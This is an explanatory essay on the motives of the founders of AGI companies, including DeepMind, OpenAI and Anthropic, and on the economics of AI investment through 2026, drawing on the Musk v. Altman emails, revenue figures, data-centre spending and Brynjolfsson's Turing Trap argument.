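Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010, when few researchers would admit to working on AGI. At a conference in San Francisco that August, Hassabis began to describe different approaches to building AGI, but paused before saying "AGI". Hodson writes in *DeepMind and Google* that Hassabis seemed to have only just noticed he was stating his ambition aloud.

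By 2015 he had stopped hesitating. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) reported that at a Royal Society meeting in London he called DeepMind an "Apollo Program" with two steps, to "solve intelligence" and then to "use it to solve everything else". Google had by then bought the company, reportedly for half a billion dollars, soon after DeepMind published a program that taught itself to play Atari games. The founders had made Google agree that nobody would use their work for espionage or defence, and that an ethics board would oversee it as they came closer to their goal.

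OpenAI began as a non-profit in December 2015. Its founders included Elon Musk, the engineers Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, and Sam Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator. In their launch announcement, they promised to advance digital intelligence in the way most likely to benefit humanity, with no need to make a financial return. They wrote that human-level AI could do society enormous good, and enormous damage if people built or used it badly. OpenAI's 2018 charter made artificial general intelligence (AGI) the official goal.

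Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. They announced that they would build more reliable and general AI systems. In a 2023 statement of its views on safety, Anthropic said that nobody yet knew how to make very powerful systems behave well, and that researchers needed access to the most advanced models to find out.

Musk started xAI in 2023 to "understand the true nature of the universe". Liang Wenfeng, a Chinese hedge-fund manager, founded DeepSeek the same year and told interviewers that its goal was AGI. Sutskever left OpenAI and in 2024 co-founded Safe Superintelligence, which promised that safe superintelligence would be its only product. Fortune's *Google DeepMind AI researcher David Silver leaves to found AI startup* (2026) reported that Silver, one of DeepMind's first employees, had left to start Ineffable Intelligence, then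 a few months old. Google DeepMind now says on its website that AGI could drive one of the greatest transformations in history.

The founders gave five kinds of reasons for building human-level AI: curiosity, benefit to others, the claim that a careful builder should build it first, wealth and control, and the wish to outlive or succeed humanity. Most gave more than one, though hardly any mentioned wealth or control in public.

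### Curiosity and glory

Hassabis ran a games company before taking a doctorate in neuroscience, for which he studied memory and imagination. According to Digitopoly's *Book Review* (2026), he enjoyed pursuing scientific goals but not the slow pace of academic laboratories, and he preferred modelling intelligence to measuring it in people. A company that did fundamental research suited him, and nothing else quite like it existed at the time.

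Hassabis has since described a larger aim to Sebastian Mallaby, who interviewed him for more than thirty hours and published a biography of him in 2026. According to CFR, the think tank where Mallaby works, Hassabis told him that the "true reason" to build AI was to "draw closer to what might be called God", meaning whatever intelligence may have designed the world. Mallaby concluded that Hassabis wants scientific enlightenment rather than money or power. Mallaby also spoke to rivals and an estranged co-founder, so he did not have to rely only on Hassabis's account.

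A *Book review* of the biography on the forum LessWrong adds that Hassabis wants to surpass Newton and Einstein at understanding reality, and that he identifies strongly with Ender Wiggin, the boy in a science-fiction novel on whom a war between two intelligent species depends. Surpassing Newton requires beating rivals to the answer, whereas a person who only wants to know how the universe works should be content if a rival finds it first and publishes it.

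Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks made most of these companies possible, was the frankest about being motivated by curiosity. He was the keynote speaker at the same Royal Society meeting, where The New Yorker's reporter overheard him talking to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Hinton did not expect human-level AI before 2070. He said that he was "in the camp that is hopeless", and that political systems would use AI to terrorise people. When Bostrom asked why he was doing the research, then, Hinton said that he could give the usual arguments, but admitted that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet".

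The reporter was reminded of J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that built the atomic bomb. Oppenheimer used the phrase "technically sweet" in April 1954, at the government hearing on his security clearance (Polenberg 2002, *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*), to explain why he had stopped opposing the hydrogen bomb. In 1949 he and other government advisers had recommended against a crash programme to build it, partly on moral grounds and partly because no design looked workable. By 1951 there was a very good design. He testified that when people see something technically sweet, they go ahead and do it, and argue about what to do with it only after it has worked. He thought the same had happened with the atomic bomb.

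Oppenheimer was describing a love of science, but he also meant that moral objections that had seemed serious while the weapon looked impossible lost their force once somebody knew how to make it. Hinton's case was easier in 2015 because he thought the danger was more than fifty years away. He left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risks, and said part of him regretted his life's work. He consoled himself with what he called the normal excuse, that somebody else would have done it if he hadn't.

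Futurism's *Why Should We Bother Building Human-Level AI?* collected five shorter answers at a conference held by the Prague company GoodAI in August 2018. Ryota Kanai, who runs the company Araya, wanted "to understand ourselves". Kenneth Stanley of Uber's AI laboratory gave much the same reason, and hoped people would also learn how to make their lives better. Tomas Mikolov of Facebook thought human-level AI would make life more efficient and help guide humanity. Pavel Kordik, co-founder of Recombee, suggested "to create a singularity, perhaps" (a runaway acceleration of technology). Ben Goertzel of SingularityNET, who had popularised the term AGI, called AI a great intellectual challenge that could do more good than any other invention except superhuman AI.

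This was a lightning round, held largely for fun, and nobody had time to prepare an argument. But quick answers may show what a researcher thinks of first better than prepared ones do. All five worked for or ran companies, yet none mentioned profit or competitors. Kanai and Stanley gave the same reason Turing gave on the radio in 1951.

### Cures and abundance

DeepMind's second step, to "solve everything else", is close to Good's argument for the last invention. Hassabis told the Royal Society meeting that climate change, disease and poverty might be too complex for even the cleverest people to solve, and that artificial scientists could help. Dario Amodei made the case in more detail in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He thought powerful AI could fit fifty to a hundred years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten years.

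Altman has written more about wealth. In *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021) he proposed taxing large companies and private land in the United States and giving the proceeds to every adult. He calculated that the tax could pay each adult about $13,500 a year within a decade, because AI would make the companies and land much more valuable. An AI company could supply the technology, but the payments would also require the government to impose the tax.

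These benefits are probably the best reason anyone has offered for building human-level AI. If Amodei is right about medicine, each year of delay would lead to many preventable deaths. But some of the benefits may not require general AI. AlphaFold, the DeepMind program for which Hassabis shared the 2024 Nobel prize in chemistry, was built only to predict the shapes of proteins.

Founders' promises of cures are weak evidence of their motives. A founder who cared only about money would make the same promise, because it is easy to make and appeals to staff, customers and governments. The promise also can't explain why a founder would start a new company when others are already pursuing the same cures.

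### Getting there before someone worse

The race argument does explain this. It is the claim that one should build a dangerous technology because others will build it anyway, and do it worse. Altman made this argument to Musk in an email on 25 May 2015, reproduced in the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. He thought it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google" to do it first. He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI".

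Musk wrote in February 2016 that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", and that it would be very bad news if the company won, given its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". The people at DeepMind also took the danger of AI seriously. In 2011 Legg told Alexander Kruel, who was interviewing researchers, that AI was his number one risk for the century, slightly ahead of an engineered pathogen.

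Anthropic makes the same argument about AI developers in general. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, it acknowledges that AI may be one of the most dangerous technologies in history and calls its decision to build it anyway "a calculated bet". The company argues that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier.

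This reasoning has produced a growing number of competitors. Altman and Musk started OpenAI because they did not trust Google. Some of OpenAI's staff left to start Anthropic, and OpenAI's chief scientist later left to start Safe Superintelligence. Both new companies promised to put safety first. Musk came to distrust OpenAI and started xAI. One reader of the *OpenAI Email Archives* suspected that such founders mainly want to do the most important thing themselves and believe they can do it better than anyone else. If so, the reader wrote, we should see "surprisingly little sincere exploration" of joining someone else's project to improve it. This description fits Altman and Musk in 2015 better than it fits the founders of Anthropic, several of whom had spent years at OpenAI.

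In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building AGI first. Only a sincere believer in the race argument would have much reason to make that promise. OpenAI decides for itself when another project qualifies, and it has gone on competing.

Oppenheimer's testimony suggests that we can also test the race argument by looking at what people do when the rival disappears. The Manhattan Project began from fear that Germany would build the bomb, but he told the hearing that he did not think his laboratory had ever worked harder than in the months after Germany surrendered. He explained that the war with Japan was still going on and the scientists wanted the bomb ready in case it was needed. They had found another reason to hurry when the first no longer applied. OpenAI's founders also acquired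 new rivals. In July 2017 Musk sent Brockman and Sutskever a news report about China's plans for AI and suggested that these were "another reason to change course". Brockman agreed, and replied with a plan for OpenAI to add a for-profit business in 2018 and eventually become a government project.

### Wealth and control

Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million, left its board in 2018 and sued in 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of turning a charity into a business for their own gain. The lawsuit made public many of the founders' emails and parts of Brockman's private journal. The table compares some of these private writings with what the founders said, or planned to say, in public.

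| Subject | For the public | In private |
|---|---|---|
| The launch | OpenAI will work for humanity as a whole (announcement, December 2015) | "The whole point of this release is to attract top talent" (Musk, December 2015) |
| Openness | Giving research away is best for now, though perhaps not later (Brockman's answer for Wired, March 2016) | Sharing everything is right for now "for recruitment purposes" (Sutskever, January 2016) |
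| Control | No one company or person should control AI (Musk's answer for The New York Times, April 2016) | "I would unequivocally have initial control of the company" (Musk, September 2017) |
| Money | OpenAI has no need to make a financial return (announcement, December 2015) | "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" (Brockman's journal, 2017) |

The gap is narrowest on openness. Brockman told Wired that OpenAI might one day keep dangerous research to itself, and left out only that sharing research helped it hire. Musk's remark about talent does not show that the launch announcement was insincere, because a founder who truly wanted to benefit humanity would also need to hire good researchers, and might well attract them by telling them about that aim.

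The messages about control are harder to reconcile. By 2017 the founders had concluded that OpenAI needed far more money than donors were likely to give. OpenAI says this became clear during its work on a program that played the video game *Dota 2*, which needed much more computing power than expected. In July 2017 Sutskever estimated that AGI would take up to $10 billion of hardware. All four men therefore considered adding a company that could take investment, and argued about who would run it. Musk wrote that his initial control would change quickly, and that on a board of sixteen he would have only a quarter of the influence.

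Sutskever and Brockman were not reassured, and on 20 September they wrote to Musk and Altman that the founders had created OpenAI to avoid an "AGI dictatorship", but that the proposed structure would let Musk become a dictator if he chose to. They also told Altman that they did not understand why he wanted so much to be chief executive, since his stated reasons kept changing, and asked him, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" They admitted that they had not objected to Musk's terms sooner because they had let the prospect of a financial return in two or three years drive their decisions. Musk replied within ten minutes that he had had enough of providing "free funding for you to create a startup".

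Brockman's journal shows some of the same conflict. In an entry about getting free of Musk, he asked what would get him to a billion dollars, and wrote that accepting Musk's terms would "nuke" "our ability to choose" and "the economics". A later entry reads "It would be nice to be making the billions", as Roytburg reported in *Musk vs. Altman* (2026).

OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) prints longer extracts from Brockman's journal and accuses Musk of quoting it selectively. Musk's lawyers had quoted Brockman writing that he did not want to say they were committed to the non-profit, because if they set up a for-profit company three months later "then it was a lie". In the longer extract, he goes on to suggest saying instead that they had concerns and wanted to see how much money they could raise. That sounds more like trying not to deceive Musk than planning to. But in the same entry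 Brockman expected that Musk's account "will correctly be that we weren't honest with him in the end". He also thought it would be "pretty morally bankrupt" to take the non-profit from Musk and convert it without him. OpenAI created its for-profit arm in 2019, the year after Musk left. It maintains that Musk had agreed to the idea in 2017 and, when he quit, encouraged the others to raise billions.

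OpenAI, Musk's opponent in the case, also claims that he wanted majority ownership and to accumulate $80 billion for a city on Mars, and that he talked about his children controlling AGI. Musk's own emails show that he wanted control, but not whether he wanted it for its own sake or because he trusted nobody else with AGI.

The trial opened in Oakland in April 2026. Brockman testified that his stake in OpenAI was worth almost $30 billion, and Musk's lawyer asked why he had not given most of it to the non-profit, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's Lawyer Pushes OpenAI's Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026). Yuan's *Personal diary of OpenAI's Brockman revealed to US jury in Musk lawsuit* (2026) reports that Brockman denied ever promising Musk that OpenAI would stay a non-profit. Altman told the jury that the founders had started OpenAI partly because they "didn't think AGI could be under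 the control of any one person".

On 18 May, after deliberating for about two hours, the nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late. AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that their verdict was advisory, but that the judge adopted it and dismissed his claims. The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit* points out that the jurors rejected the case on procedural grounds, not on its merits. The court therefore never ruled on whether Altman and Brockman had betrayed the charity, or on why they had founded it.

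### Outliving or succeeding humanity

A few people in the industry have hoped that machines would do more than serve us. Musk has often said that he helped start OpenAI because of an argument with Larry Page, a co-founder of Google. The fullest account is from The New York Times, quoted in a reader's comment on the *OpenAI Email Archives*. At a party, Page described a future in which people merged with machines, many kinds of intelligence competed for resources, and the best won. Musk objected that the machines would destroy humanity. Page called him a "specieist", someone who favours humans over the digital life of the future. Musk is the main public source for this quarrel and has benefited from telling the story, although other guests reportedly gathered to listen.

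Altman expressed a milder version in his 2017 essay *The Merge*. He expected humans to be the first species to design its own descendants. He thought we could either serve as the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence and then fade away, or find a way to merge with it, and he preferred to merge. Others hope to live longer. Bostrom, who is not a founder but influenced several of them, wore an ankle band in 2015 with the contact details of a company that would freeze his body when he died. He hoped that future technology could revive him or upload his mind to a computer.

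Many people could share the wish for a longer life, and a machine that granted it would benefit people besides its builders. Replacing humanity is much harder to justify. Most people have not accepted the argument that digital minds would live better lives than ours and that their arrival would be no loss, and a company that acted on it would be deciding for them.

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who had co-led Google's AI ethics team, and the philosopher Émile P. Torres argue in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024) that such hopes, found in a cluster of overlapping ideologies, are the main force behind the race to build AGI. The acronym stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Adherents of the first four, roughly, hope to use technology to transcend human limits and spread through space. Rationalists try to improve human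 reasoning, effective altruists try to use evidence to do the most good they can, and longtermists give great weight to the people who might live in the far future. Gebru and Torres trace the cluster to twentieth-century eugenics, partly through the biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" and was president of the British Eugenics Society.

Their best evidence is about people and money. Peter Thiel, who had supported organisations devoted to the singularity, invested early in DeepMind. So did Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds research on the risk of human extinction and later led Anthropic's first round of investment. Open Philanthropy, a foundation with close ties to effective altruism, granted OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Bostrom told The New Yorker that his background was transhumanism. In 2015 his Oxford institute shared offices with the Centre for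 Effective Altruism. By the end of that year, Altman and Musk had both read his book *Superintelligence* and met him.

In 2023, James Hughes and Eli Sennesh replied to an earlier version of the thesis, arguing that it treated movements with very different politics as something like a conspiracy and overlooked a long left-wing tradition of hoping to improve human life through technology. Other critics point out that some of the fiercest opponents of building AGI come from inside the cluster. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the rationalist movement, called on governments in 2023 to shut down all large AI training runs. Gebru and Torres answer that people enthusiastic about AGI and people alarmed by it share the key belief that AGI is coming and will decide humanity's future.

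That answer is partly convincing, because the race argument starts from the same belief, but it makes the thesis so broad that it can explain both building AGI and trying to stop it. The thesis works best for 2010 to about 2017, when few ordinary investors would pay for AGI and the believers' money mattered a lot. It explains the goal itself less well, because Turing, Simon and Minsky wanted machines that could match the human mind before most of these movements existed, and Hinton was drawn to discovery without needing an ideology. It also doesn't explain the much larger sums that came later from companies and investors who expected a return. We can't judge a hope by its origin, so the claim about eugenics matters even less here.

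### Judging a founder's motive

A founder has to recruit staff and raise money, and both are easier with a good cause, as the founders of OpenAI knew. On a call in September 2017, Musk told the others that they must not "lose moral high ground" as they moved towards a for-profit structure. In an email four months later, Brockman called the moral high ground "our biggest tool" and listed staying a non-profit as one way to keep it.

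Private messages are better evidence than announcements, but they are also written with a reader in mind. When Altman proposed beating Google, he was writing to Elon Musk, who was rich and already afraid of Google. A journal is less likely to be written for someone else, but each entry records only what its writer thought on one evening, and in this case the lawyers on each side chose which entries to quote.

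A financial sacrifice is harder to fake than a stated motive. In February 2016 OpenAI was paying its founding team $275,000 a year and a small share of Y Combinator's stock. One of them had received a verbal offer of about $1.25 million a year from Facebook. The mission, or at least the company of the other researchers, evidently mattered a good deal to him. But it was not enough for everyone. When DeepMind prepared counter-offers on the day OpenAI launched, Altman wanted to raise salaries at once, even though he thought the whole team was "motivated by the mission". Two years later Brockman reported that OpenAI was losing people almost entirely over pay.

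Motives also change. Brockman's $30 billion does not show that he joined for the money, since nobody could have expected a new non-profit to make him that rich. But by September 2017 he and Sutskever had noticed that money was influencing them, and they said so in an email. The email is unusually good evidence because it reflected badly on them and they could have lost the partnership by sending it.

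A founder's motive need not affect the case for human-level AI. Stuart Sutherland made this point to Lighthill in the 1970s, and it still applies to the promise of cures. A treatment for cancer would be just as welcome from someone who wanted to be richer than Musk or greater than Newton. Motive does matter to the race argument, which justifies building a dangerous machine only if the builder is more careful than the rivals and stays that way. Anyone who makes this argument is asking to be trusted, and a wish for money, glory or control is a reason to doubt that they will stay careful when doing so requires sacrifices.

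## The money behind AGI and the demand that drew it (2020–2026)

Investors don't have to share a founder's motives, but they do need some prospect of getting their money back. In May 2019, Sam Altman told an audience in San Francisco that OpenAI had never made any revenue and had "no idea" how it might make some. He had given investors what he called a soft promise that once OpenAI had built a generally intelligent system, it would ask the system how to earn them a return. Two months later, Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI.

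Microsoft also had a more ordinary motive. That June its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, had emailed his chief executive that he was "very, very worried" about Google's lead in training large models. The email became public in 2024, during the US government's antitrust case against Google.

### What a substitute for labour would be worth

There is a simple argument for investing in AGI without knowing what it will sell, even if Altman's promise sounds absurd. The International Labour Organization estimates that workers receive a little over half of the world's income. World output is roughly $110 trillion a year, so labour income is about $55 trillion. A machine that could do any job would compete for all of it. Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett founded the start-up Mechanize in 2025 to automate all work. Its launch announcement put the figure at around $60 trillion and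 called the market "absurdly large". Nilsson had predicted an irresistible urge to replace paid workers, and these figures suggest how strong that urge might be.

No company could collect the whole $55 trillion, because customers would buy the machines only if they cost less than people. Suppose that machines did half of the world's paid work and charged a tenth of the wages they replaced. Their makers would then receive 5 per cent of today's labour income. An investor could work out what that is worth as follows:

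1. Five per cent of $55 trillion is $2.75 trillion of revenue a year.
2. If the makers keep 20 per cent of it after running costs such as staff and electricity, they have $550 billion a year.
3. If investors want a return of 10 per cent a year, the right to receive $550 billion every year forever is worth $550 billion ÷ 0.10, or $5.5 trillion.
4. If the attempt costs $3 trillion and failure returns nothing, investors break even when the chance of success is 3 ÷ 5.5, or about 55 per cent.

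All these inputs are illustrative. The table changes one at a time and leaves the others alone.

| Changed assumption | Value if it works | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | $5.5 trillion | 55% |
| Makers receive 10% of labour income | $11 trillion | 27% |
| Makers receive 2% | $2.2 trillion | Loses money even if success is certain |
| Makers keep 10% of revenue | $2.75 trillion | Loses money even if success is certain |
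| Investors want 15% a year | $3.7 trillion | 82% |
| Income starts five years later | $3.4 trillion | 88% |
| Income starts ten years later | $2.1 trillion | Loses money even if success is certain |
| Income grows by 3% a year | $7.9 trillion | 38% |

Nobody knows any of these numbers to within a factor of two, so the calculation can support almost any decision. The profit margin may be the hardest to guess. If several companies can build the machine, they will undercut one another and most of the benefit will go to their customers, which would be good for nearly everyone except the investors.

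The calculation treats $3 trillion as a single payment, but AI chips become obsolete within several years and the makers would have to keep buying new ones, which would raise the chance of success needed. The calculation also assumes that failure returns nothing. If a failed attempt at AGI still left products worth $1 trillion, the chance needed would fall from 55 to 44 per cent.

An investor in 2019 would have had little idea how likely success was. In January 2020 Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, provided some guidance in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained many models to predict the next word and found that the error fell smoothly as they used more computing power. A tenfold increase in computing power reduced the error by about 11 per cent. Spending more on computing would therefore produce a better model, at least by this measure,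 but nobody yet knew how many people would pay to use one.

### The customers OpenAI did not expect

OpenAI started selling access to its language model GPT-3 in June 2020. Other companies' programs could send it text and receive text back. OpenAI said commercial products were one way to raise enough money to develop AGI. It chose to offer a general tool and let developers find uses for it.

On 30 November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT as a free "research preview" and asked for feedback. A million people signed up within five days. Greg Brockman later told Forbes that before the launch "none of us were that enamored by it". Altman said in January 2023 that a similar model had been available to developers for about ten months, and he had expected somebody else to turn it into a chatbot. John Schulman, who led the work, told MIT Technology Review that he had expected ChatGPT to gain a following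 but not to become so popular with the general public.

Demand for ChatGPT was clearly greater than OpenAI expected. Estimates made beforehand are better evidence of this than the company's later accounts, since companies may like to describe their success as accidental. Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in The Atlantic that some employees had bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week, and that the highest guess was 100,000. In December 2022, Reuters reported that OpenAI had told investors to expect revenue of $200 million in 2023 and $1 billion in 2024. Companies seeking money usually exaggerate such forecasts, but OpenAI's revenue in 2024 was about $3.7 billion.

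People also wanted different things from AI than the investor's calculation assumes. In a 2025 study for OpenAI, Aaron Chatterji and colleagues classified a large sample of ChatGPT messages and found that by June of that year about 73 per cent had nothing to do with paid work. Most messages asked for practical advice, information or help with writing. Many of these users would never have paid anyone for the answer, so they were not using ChatGPT to replace a worker.

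Care of the elderly was a well-known need, but it had brought in little money for a general machine. Nobody had forecast a need for chatbots, yet once ChatGPT existed, hundreds of millions of people used it and enough of them paid to make it a large business. This fits Mowery and Rosenberg's distinction between need and demand. Demand for ChatGPT did not cause OpenAI to aim for AGI, which it had done for years, or to build the model behind ChatGPT, but it gave OpenAI and its rivals a reason to spend far more on later models. Google's managers declared a "code red" within weeks of ChatGPT's release, and in January 2023 Microsoft agreed to invest a reported $10 billion more in OpenAI.

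### Coding tools and agents

OpenAI did not plan its first coding tool either. Mark Chen and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2021 that GPT-3 could write simple programs from a description, although nobody had trained it specifically to do so. They trained a version on public code, and GitHub, which Microsoft owns, turned it into Copilot, an assistant that suggested the next few lines as a programmer typed.

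Anthropic's Claude Code began in 2024 as an engineer's experiment with letting a model read files and run commands on his computer. Colleagues adopted it, and Anthropic released it to the public in February 2025. By November, customers were paying for it at a rate of $1 billion a year. Claude Code is an agent, meaning it can carry out a task in many steps, such as finding a bug, changing several files and running the tests, without asking for instructions at each step.

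Programming suits these models because the work consists of text, programmers are expensive, and a computer can check much of the result by running it. Agents also changed what customers pay for. A person can type only so many questions into a chatbot, but an agent can work for hours, and companies usually pay by the amount of text it reads and writes. One busy customer can therefore spend much more than the price of a $20 monthly subscription.

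Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,719 people in May and June 2026 for *The state of AI in 2026*. They found that 31 per cent of respondents at organisations with revenue of at least $1 billion were using coding agents on a large scale. Nearly a third of all respondents said their organisation had decided against buying some software because it could build its own with these agents. So some of the money spent on these agents comes from customers' software budgets rather than from replacing their workers' wages.

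### Revenue and spending in 2026

By July 2026 ChatGPT was about to reach a billion weekly users, according to *OpenAI's ChatGPT about to reach 1B weekly users* (Hess, 2026). OpenAI had hoped to reach that number by the end of 2025.

AI companies usually report annualised revenue, which is sales over a short recent period projected over a year. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that Anthropic's was about $65 billion in July 2026, although its actual revenue for all of 2025 was just under $4.6 billion. Published figures for OpenAI disagree. Mills's sources said in late September that its annualised revenue was close to $70 billion. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that put it at $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier and 20 per cent below target. Both figures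 can be right only if they count different things. OpenAI's own method combines subscriptions with a forecast of how much customers will use its products, which leaves room for judgement.

*OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) also describes a slowdown. OpenAI lost $13.5 billion on its operations in its latest reported quarter. Its revenue is about $12.5 billion a quarter, or $50 billion a year, so it spends roughly two dollars for each one it earns. Investors still like the AI business in general. In November Anthropic raised $81 billion in the largest public share sale ever, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, after warning in its prospectus that its technology could pose an "existential risk" to humanity.

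The companies that build data centres spend far more than these two earn. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft have put $1.1 trillion into capital spending since 2023, and forecasters expected them to spend another $745 billion in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Big tech spends more than $1 trillion on AI infrastructure* (2026). Capital spending is money for long-lived assets, here mostly buildings, chips and power equipment.

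They have promised much more. *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports Bloomberg's October count of $1.3 trillion in future leases and $1.9 trillion in other orders for those four companies and Oracle. Alphabet, Google's parent, has committed over $1 trillion, nearly eight times as much as a year earlier, and Meta over $800 billion. Some of the leases last 30 years and some of the money is not for data centres, so the total does not show how much the companies will soon pay for AI. Morgan Stanley reached a similar figure in August using a different method. *Why Big Tech's AI spending is bigger than you think* (Axios, 2026) reports that it found about $3 trillion of commitments that seven companies, including the chipmaker Nvidia, did not show on their balance sheets, on top of $770 billion of debts and leases that they did.

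Until recently these companies could pay for construction from their profits. Alphabet and Meta now spend more cash than they bring in, and all five companies are borrowing to build. Fortune (2026) reported that they issued about $121 billion of bonds in 2025, up from $40 billion in 2020. The Bank of England expects AI-related bonds from the largest cloud companies to exceed $305 billion in 2026, about 8 per cent of all borrowing by companies with good credit ratings, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026).

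The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in November, called this financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warned that trouble in one place was becoming more likely to spread. Financing is circular when a supplier gives a customer the money to buy its products. In September 2025, Nvidia announced a plan to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, and OpenAI would fill its data centres with Nvidia's chips. A sale that the seller has partly funded is weaker evidence of demand than one the customer pays for from its own earnings, even though the chips are real and people use them.

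The commitments are also weaker evidence of present confidence than they appear. A columnist for Advisor Perspectives (2026) pointed out that companies can no longer simply stop spending if chatbots and coding tools disappoint, because they have signed long contracts for memory chips, power and buildings. The $3 trillion reflects what managers expected when they signed. Because of these contracts, much of the computing power needed for more general AI may arrive even if managers change their minds.

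### Whether the spending needs human-level AI

Even if nobody ever builds human-level AI, $3 trillion of spending would pay for itself if it brought in $1.5 trillion of revenue a year, assuming the same 20 per cent margin and 10 per cent return as before. Consultants at Bain put the revenue needed by the whole industry at about $2 trillion a year by 2030. *Data-Center Buildout Goes Big* compares that figure with the combined 2024 earnings of six of the largest technology companies. OpenAI and Anthropic together have annualised revenue of $115 billion to $135 billion on the figures above. The cloud companies also sell their own AI, but much of their AI income comes from renting computers to OpenAI and Anthropic, so adding it to the total would count some money twice.

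Chatbot subscriptions alone could not fill the gap. Even if a billion people each paid $20 a month, subscriptions would bring in $240 billion a year, and most users pay nothing. The products would have to do a lot of paid work, or help people do it. If companies charged a quarter of the wages their products replaced, the products would need to take over about 11 per cent of the world's paid work to bring in $1.5 trillion. That would be an enormous change, but AI could reach that share through office work alone.

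Customers report mixed results from AI. Only 37 per cent of respondents in Tinkoff and colleagues' survey said that AI had added anything to their organisation's operating profit, about the same share as in 2025. About 6 per cent attributed at least 5 per cent of that profit to AI and called its effect significant. Yet 80 per cent said that AI made them personally more productive. These figures are respondents' impressions, and McKinsey, which ran the survey, sells advice on turning such productivity into profit. The time workers save doesn't necessarily raise profit, even if they use it for other useful work. Most respondents expected their organisations to spend more on AI, although about a fifth said that its running costs had already limited their organisations' use of it. Customers whose profits haven't risen may still be learning to use AI well, but they can't keep buying it for decades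 without a return.

Managers at the large companies mostly defend their spending with arguments that don't depend on AGI. Susan Li, Meta's chief financial officer, told analysts in October 2026 that the money would support both the core business and new AI projects. Andy Jassy of Amazon compared the present with the early years of the company's cloud business, when it built computers for several years before demand caught up. According to The Next Web's *Big Tech holds nearly $2.4 trillion in spending commitments for AI*, however, the earlier build-out cost a fraction as much.

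Some of them have also admitted that they fear being left behind. Mark Zuckerberg said in September 2025 that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that Meta ran a greater risk by building too slowly if superintelligence came soon. A company with Meta's income could reasonably risk overspending even if superintelligence were unlikely. The prospect of AGI can therefore be a motive for spending the next hundred billion dollars, even though that spending might be profitable without AGI.

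According to The Information, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed in 2023 that OpenAI would have achieved AGI when its systems could generate about $100 billion in profits. By that definition, a very successful set of office tools could count as AGI, and a machine that equalled people at everything might not if competitors sold the same thing cheaply.

The way companies make useful AI products may lead towards human-level AI. Training a large model costs a great deal, but a company can sell the same model to programmers, lawyers and people who want a recipe. Each new ability brings in customers without requiring a separate product. Makers of care robots can't do this, because a hoist can't also be sold as a bathing aid. For work on a screen, a general model has become the cheap way to meet many narrow demands. Companies therefore have a reason to add abilities as long as each one earns more than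 it costs, but that could leave them well short of everything people can do.

### The Turing Trap

A company can sell useful products that help workers or replace them. Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist at Stanford, argued in *The Turing Trap* (2022) that companies have too much reason to replace workers.

Brynjolfsson imagined that Daedalus, the inventor in Greek myth, had built machines to do all the work of his time, such as herding sheep, making pots and weaving tunics. The Greeks would have had complete leisure, but they would still have used clay pots and died of ordinary infections. Most of the improvement in living standards since then has come from things that nobody in ancient Greece could make. He concluded that machines which let people do new things create more value than machines which copy what people already do.

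He also argues that workers keep their bargaining power when machines augment them, because employers still need them and they can demand a share of what they produce. If machines replace them, they lose that power, and eventually some political power too. This is a trap because they have no way to improve their position once those who control the machines no longer need anything from them.

Brynjolfsson thought that engineers, managers and governments each push towards replacing workers with machines. Since Turing, engineers have treated matching a human as the great challenge. Managers find it easier to put a machine in a worker's place than to redesign the work around both. Governments usually tax wages more heavily than capital. He compared two businesses that each make a billion dollars of profit with AI, one with a thousand employees and one with none. The government collects payroll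 and income taxes only from the first, so the tax system favours the second.

Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who shared the 2024 Nobel prize, has made a closely related case with Pascual Restrepo. They worry most about "so-so" automation, in which a machine is only slightly cheaper than the worker it replaces. Self-checkout tills are one of their examples. The worker loses the job, but society gains little because the work costs nearly as much as before.

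Society can even lose when an employer automates a job. Suppose a worker earns $30 an hour in a job that pays well for that kind of work, and could produce only $20 an hour in the next best job. A machine can do the first job for $27 an hour, so the employer buys it and saves $3. But society has spent $27 to free an hour of labour worth $20, so it is $7 worse off. This happens because the employer compares the cost of the machine with the wage, which is higher than the value of what the worker could produce elsewhere. A tax on wages widens that gap. Acemoglu, Restrepo and Andrea Manera estimated that the United States taxed labour at an effective rate of 25 to 33 per cent, but software and equipment at only about 5 per cent after the tax cuts of 2017.

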